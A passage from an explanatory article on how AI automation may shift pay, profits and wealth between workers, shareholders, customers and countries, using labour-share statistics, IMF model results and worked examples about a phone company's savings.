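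In August 2026, pay grew by 5.0% for people who had changed jobs and 3.6% for those who hadn't, according to the Atlanta Fed. Employers can be choosier when more people apply. An office that used to train school leavers as receptionists may hire graduates instead at the same wage, and the school leavers then compete for jobs in shops and kitchens.

Garcia and Glasner (2026) studied 44 years of American pay data in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*. They found that wage inequality rose mainly in two long periods of high unemployment, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s and from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. In the first period, pay at the 10th percentile fell after inflation, while pay at the 90th percentile grew by a little under 1% a year. Broad pay growth came almost entirely when unemployment had stayed at or below 5% for at least three years.

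Unemployment is low, at 4.1% in October 2026, but employers are hiring and laying off few people. Garcia and Glasner note that real pay growth turned negative over the past year despite low unemployment. The unemployment rate may not reflect how rarely workers now get a chance to change jobs.

The two explanations are hard to separate because AI could be part of the reason for low hiring. If offices take on fewer young clerks, some of those people will apply to shops and warehouses, which will have less need to raise pay. Pay growth would then slow even in jobs that AI can't do. But Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced job advertisements in Texas by 2.6%, which suggests that this effect was still small in 2025 compared with the general slowdown in hiring.

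### People who disappear from the pay data

Average pay can rise just because lower-paid workers have lost their jobs, as it did in the workforce of 100 when the clerks lost their jobs. Edlich and Slok use average pay by occupation, so their method could miss this harm or even count it as a gain. Employment of data entry keyers fell by 14% between 2022 and 2024, while their average real pay rose by 3.2%. The keyers who stayed may have received raises, or the average may have risen only because the lowest-paid keyers lost their jobs first.

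Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by separating people who stayed with the same employer from new hires. Among workers of all ages who stayed, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Young people's starting pay had no clear link with exposure. Both differences were small compared with the change in employment. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and commission, so a cut in a call centre's sales commission would not appear in them.

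The Atlanta Fed's wage tracker follows the same people, so changes in who is working don't distort it as they do an average, but it includes only people who report a wage in both interviews. A clerk who lost a $20-an-hour job is therefore left out if they have no job at the second interview. If they have found one at $15, the tracker records a 25% pay cut, but this barely affects the result because the tracker reports the median, which changes little when a small minority lose a lot.

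Young people who can't find a first job are the hardest group to track in pay and jobs data. They have no earlier wage for comparison, and layoff counts and measures of workers' pay both leave them out. If AI has mainly reduced hiring so far, as the payroll records suggest, they bear most of the loss.

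## Who receives the money that firms save?

Pay ratios leave out profits. When a firm replaces a worker with an AI agent, money it used to pay in wages may become income for its shareholders, so income inequality can rise even as wages become more equal. Lower prices can also help low-paid workers. A cleaner on $15 an hour is better off if her phone bill falls.

### Dividing four dollars

Suppose a phone company pays $5 to have a person answer a customer's query, and an AI agent can do it for $1, including the cost of checking and errors. If the company switches to the agent, the person loses $5 of work and the company saves $4. That $4 can go to the company's owners as profit, to the AI supplier through a higher price, to customers through lower bills, or to the remaining staff through higher pay. The table shows four simplified cases.

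| Situation | Owners | AI supplier | Customers | Remaining staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one phone company uses the agent | $4.00 | – | – | – |
| All phone companies use it and compete on price | – | – | $4.00 | – |
| The only AI supplier raises the cost of a query to $4.50 | $0.50 | $3.50 | – | – |
| Phone companies barely compete, and staff win half the profit | $2.00 | – | – | $2.00 |

The second case may follow the first. The first company to use the agent keeps its prices the same and earns $4 more per query. Once its rivals have the same agent, one of them cuts its prices to win customers and the others have to follow. If customers can't easily switch to another company, prices may take years to fall or never fall.

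An AI supplier without competitors can take most of the $4, but it can't take more than $4, because the phone company would go back to using a person if the total cost rose above $5. For the same reason, a monopoly price protects replaceable workers' pay in Jackson and Kanik's model.

Falling prices suggest that model suppliers have so far competed hard, though sellers of finished agents such as Fin don't seem to pass on all of the savings. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) explains why competition might weaken. Companies with more data and computing power build better models, which they can use to develop the next ones faster. A few firms might then dominate the market, and their owners would receive most of the returns.

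Staff can bargain only over profit that competition has left in the company, and to win a share of it they need to be hard to replace. If the remaining call handlers strike for higher pay, the company can give their calls to the agent too, but it can't use the agent to replace the engineers who repair its network. Any part of the $4 that reaches staff is therefore likely to go to people who already earned more than the call handlers.

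### Who owns the shares?

Profits go mostly to rich households. In the third quarter of 2025, the wealthiest 1% of American households held 50.2% of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, the next 9% held 37.2%, and the bottom half held 1.1%, according to Federal Reserve figures quoted in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). The bottom half's share was also 1.1% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

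If American households own the phone company in these proportions and it keeps the whole $4, the top 1% get $2.01, the next 9% get $1.49, the next 40% get 46 cents and the bottom half get 4 cents.

Workplace pensions spread ownership more widely, though a call handler with no pension savings gets nothing from them. In defined-contribution pensions, where the payout depends on how the investments perform, the top 1% hold only 11.8% of the total. This figure adds two Federal Reserve series, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* percentiles and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*.

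Shareholders can also profit years before firms save any money, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, after an AI-driven rally. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1% held 31.7% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, and attributes the recent increase mainly to three years of rising share prices. A fall in share prices would reverse some of these gains.

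Who gets the money also affects how many jobs it creates. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* uses estimates that households in the top fifth by income spend 0.8 cents more when their wealth grows by a dollar, and other households 7.5 cents more. Given how shares are divided between these two groups, a dollar of extra share value adds about 1.6 cents of spending. Suppose investors value the phone company at 20 times its yearly profit. An extra $4 of profit a year then makes its shares worth $80 more, and shareholders spend about $1.28 more a year. Customers who got the same $4 through lower bills would probably spend most of it, which would create more work for displaced clerks.

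### More equal wages, less equal wealth

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models wages and ownership together. It finds that AI could make wages more equal while making wealth less equal.

The data come from a British survey of 28,588 employees that covers both pay and assets and ended in March 2020. The occupations that score highest on Felten's measure of exposure to AI, which together account for 30% of all hours worked, are classed as exposed. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had an exposed job, compared with 15% at the 10th. The top tenth by income also owned the most wealth and kept the largest proportion of it in risky assets such as company shares.

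The model treats each percentile of workers as a separate industry, in which capital (machines and software, including AI) does a share α of the tasks. Pay in an industry is

(1 − α) × η × Y ÷ l

where Y is the output of the whole economy, η is the industry's weight in it and l is the number of workers. AI raises α most in exposed industries, which lowers pay there. It also raises Y, which increases pay everywhere. Suppose capital does 40% of the tasks in every industry and AI raises total output by 10.6%, the model's main estimate. Where α stays at 40%, pay rises by 10.6%. Where α rises to 50%, pay falls by about 8%.

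Owners gain because AI increases demand for capital and people don't save enough to meet it, so the return on capital rises. Saving is limited in the model by a 4.5% chance each year that a household loses everything it owns. This is unrealistic, but it represents things like ageing technology and wealth that doesn't pass fully to the next generation. Only a tenth of households in the model can invest in firms.

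Nobody knows how much national income AI will shift from workers to capital. Rockall and colleagues assume a shift of 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, because that is how much the capital share rose between 1980 and 2014. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything. The table shows changes in Gini points.

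| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces workers in exposed tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to use | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

Earlier automation hit low earners hardest and widened the wage gap. AI in this model narrows the gap because it mainly replaces high earners' work. The gap barely narrows, however, if AI also makes workers more valuable, since well-paid people benefit most from that. The industries' weights in the model must add up to one, so when professionals' work gets more weight, cleaners' work gets less, and low-paid workers' wages can even fall.

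In the last scenario, firms pay to adopt AI and adopt it only where it saves money. Replacing an expensive worker saves more, so firms use much more AI than in the other scenarios, and the capital share rises by 10.2 points. This assumes that the cost of adoption falls by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did.

In the model, a 5.5-point rise in the capital share raises the wealth Gini by about 7 points, whether AI displaces machine operators or lawyers. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumed shift towards capital and on how few households own firms. All firms in the model compete, so a dominant AI supplier could make wealth even more unequal than the model predicts.

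The wage result is probably too optimistic for the lowest-paid workers. Nobody in the model loses a job or changes occupation, so it leaves out displaced clerks competing with cleaners for work.

Rockall and colleagues also tried a 15% tax on capital, with the revenue divided equally among all households. In the last scenario, the tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cuts output by 26.9%, which more than offsets the gain from AI. The tax applies to all capital, including ordinary machines, so these results are a poor guide to what a tax on AI profits alone would do.

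### Is income already shifting to owners?

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Another official measure of workers' share fell to 53.0%, the lowest since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This measure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

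Only part of the rest is profit. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article from the Tax Foundation think tank, DiSalvo and York break down each dollar of gross domestic income using early figures for the second quarter of 2026.

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| After-tax profits, interest and rent | about 17 |
| Income of proprietors and partners | 6.7 |
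| Depreciation | about 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Gross income includes depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, even though nobody receives it as income. Computers go out of date quickly, so a boom in data centres can lower workers' share of gross income before it makes anyone richer. Higher tariffs also lower workers' share, because gross income includes the government's revenue from them.

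Excluding depreciation and these taxes, employees get 68.3% of income, about the same as in the late 1940s but well below the 75% of the 1970s. The share that clearly goes to owners has risen from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The shift towards owners is real, but smaller than the headlines about record lows suggest.

Most of the fall in the business measure also came too early for AI agents to have caused it. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a blog post from the New York Fed, says that this measure stayed around 63% for much of the late 20th century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. By June 2026 it was only 1.6 points below its level before the pandemic. The decline since the pandemic has resembled the pattern in earlier recoveries from recessions, and it came from declines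 within industries rather than from the growth of industries with few workers.

Economists have several explanations for the long decline in the labour share, including new technology, the growth of very large "superstar" firms, and companies charging prices further above their costs. GDN Online adds weaker unions and globalisation. Some of the decline also comes from business owners, many of them in professional services, finance and health care, who report what they earn from their own work as profit to pay less tax. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to this practice, according to *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* in the economics newsletter econjared.

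Workers' share of output falls when output per hour grows faster than pay after inflation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1.0%, so the share shrank by roughly 1%, or about half a percentage point. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947. Pay has therefore fallen behind while productivity grew at its usual rate, so there is little reason to think that AI is the main cause. AI could still have contributed, for example by making workers more cautious about asking for raises.

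The labour share also does not show which workers get the money. It includes the pay of executives and AI engineers, so it could rise while clerks and cleaners fell further behind.

### Do lower prices help poor households more?

Price cuts spread the savings much more evenly than profits do. In 2024, the highest-income fifth of American households received 52% of all income and the lowest fifth received 3%, according to Barr. If phone bills were proportional to income, the lowest fifth would get 12 cents of the $4. If every household paid the same bill, the lowest fifth would get 80 cents. Actual bills are somewhere in between, since a household with 17 times the income doesn't buy 17 times as much phone service. If the $4 became profit instead, the bottom half of households by wealth would get only 4 cents.

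Whether poor households gain more relative to their income depends on what gets cheaper. Suppose a household on $25,000 a year spends $1,000 on phone and internet, and one on $150,000 spends $2,000. A 10% price cut would save the first household 0.4% of its income and the second 0.13%. Cheaper investment advice would save richer households more as a share of income, because poor households buy hardly any.

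Office work's share of a price also limits how far that price can fall. If clerical work and customer service account for 5% of a phone bill, making them 80% cheaper lowers the bill by 4%, which saves the poorer household $40 a year. A clerk who becomes a cleaner and earns $15 an hour instead of $20 loses about $10,400 a year. Poor households spend much of their money on rent, food and heating, and office work is probably a small part of what those cost.

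Agents may help poor households more by providing services they could never afford. Barr mentions tutoring, coaching and help with writing. A family that can't pay a tutor $40 an hour gains a lot from an AI tutor that costs a few cents, though most of that gain wouldn't show up in income statistics. So far, however, better-educated people use AI more. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. This contradicts Autor's remark that people across education groups now use AI equally.

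### Countries that sell office work

The worker who loses the $5 of work and the people who share the $4 saved may live in different countries. If the phone company's call centre is in Manila, the Philippines loses the pay, while the savings go mainly to American shareholders, customers and AI companies. A Philippine outsourcing firm could use agents itself to try to keep the savings, but its American clients can push for lower prices by threatening to switch to a competitor. Employment in the Philippine industry was still growing in 2025, so a large-scale loss of pay there is still only a risk.

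Pay that is low by American standards can be good pay locally, so losing these jobs could narrow the gap within a poor country and widen the gap between countries. In a made-up poor country, two of every ten workers answer calls for foreign companies at $800 a month, and the other eight earn $300 in farming and local services. Average pay is $400, and a rich country's average of $4,000 is ten times as high. If agents take over the calls and the two workers find local jobs at $300, everyone in the poor country earns $300. Pay there is now equal, but the rich country's average is more than 13 times as high, even if nobody's pay in the rich country has changed.

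The IMF's main estimate for the world economy also suggests that AI could widen the gap between countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models countries that differ in how exposed their industries are to AI, how well prepared they are to use it, and how easily they can get data and technology. It finds that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the IMF's growth estimate, so it is not separate evidence.

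Low exposure to AI limits a country's losses as well as its gains. The IMF classes 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed to AI and 26% in low-income countries, according to Inshorts' *AI may widen global inequality, warns IMF in new report*. A country where most people farm has little office work to lose. The Philippines and other countries that built up exports of office work have more to lose, and an average for all poorer countries hides that difference.

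Investment could widen the gap further. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if companies in rich countries use the most advanced AI to automate work, they may attract investment that would otherwise have gone to poorer countries. Companies open offices in Manila partly because wages are lower there, which matters less if an agent does the work.

Ide and Talamàs's model suggests that cheap agents could also help poorer countries where skilled advice is scarce. A clinic without a specialist or a small firm without an accountant may gain more from an agent than an American business that already employs both. But the people who gain may not be the ones who lose call centre jobs, and some governments are less able to compensate those who lose. The United States can tax the American shareholders who receive the $4 and support displaced American workers, but the Philippines generally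 can't tax those shareholders to support its own workers.
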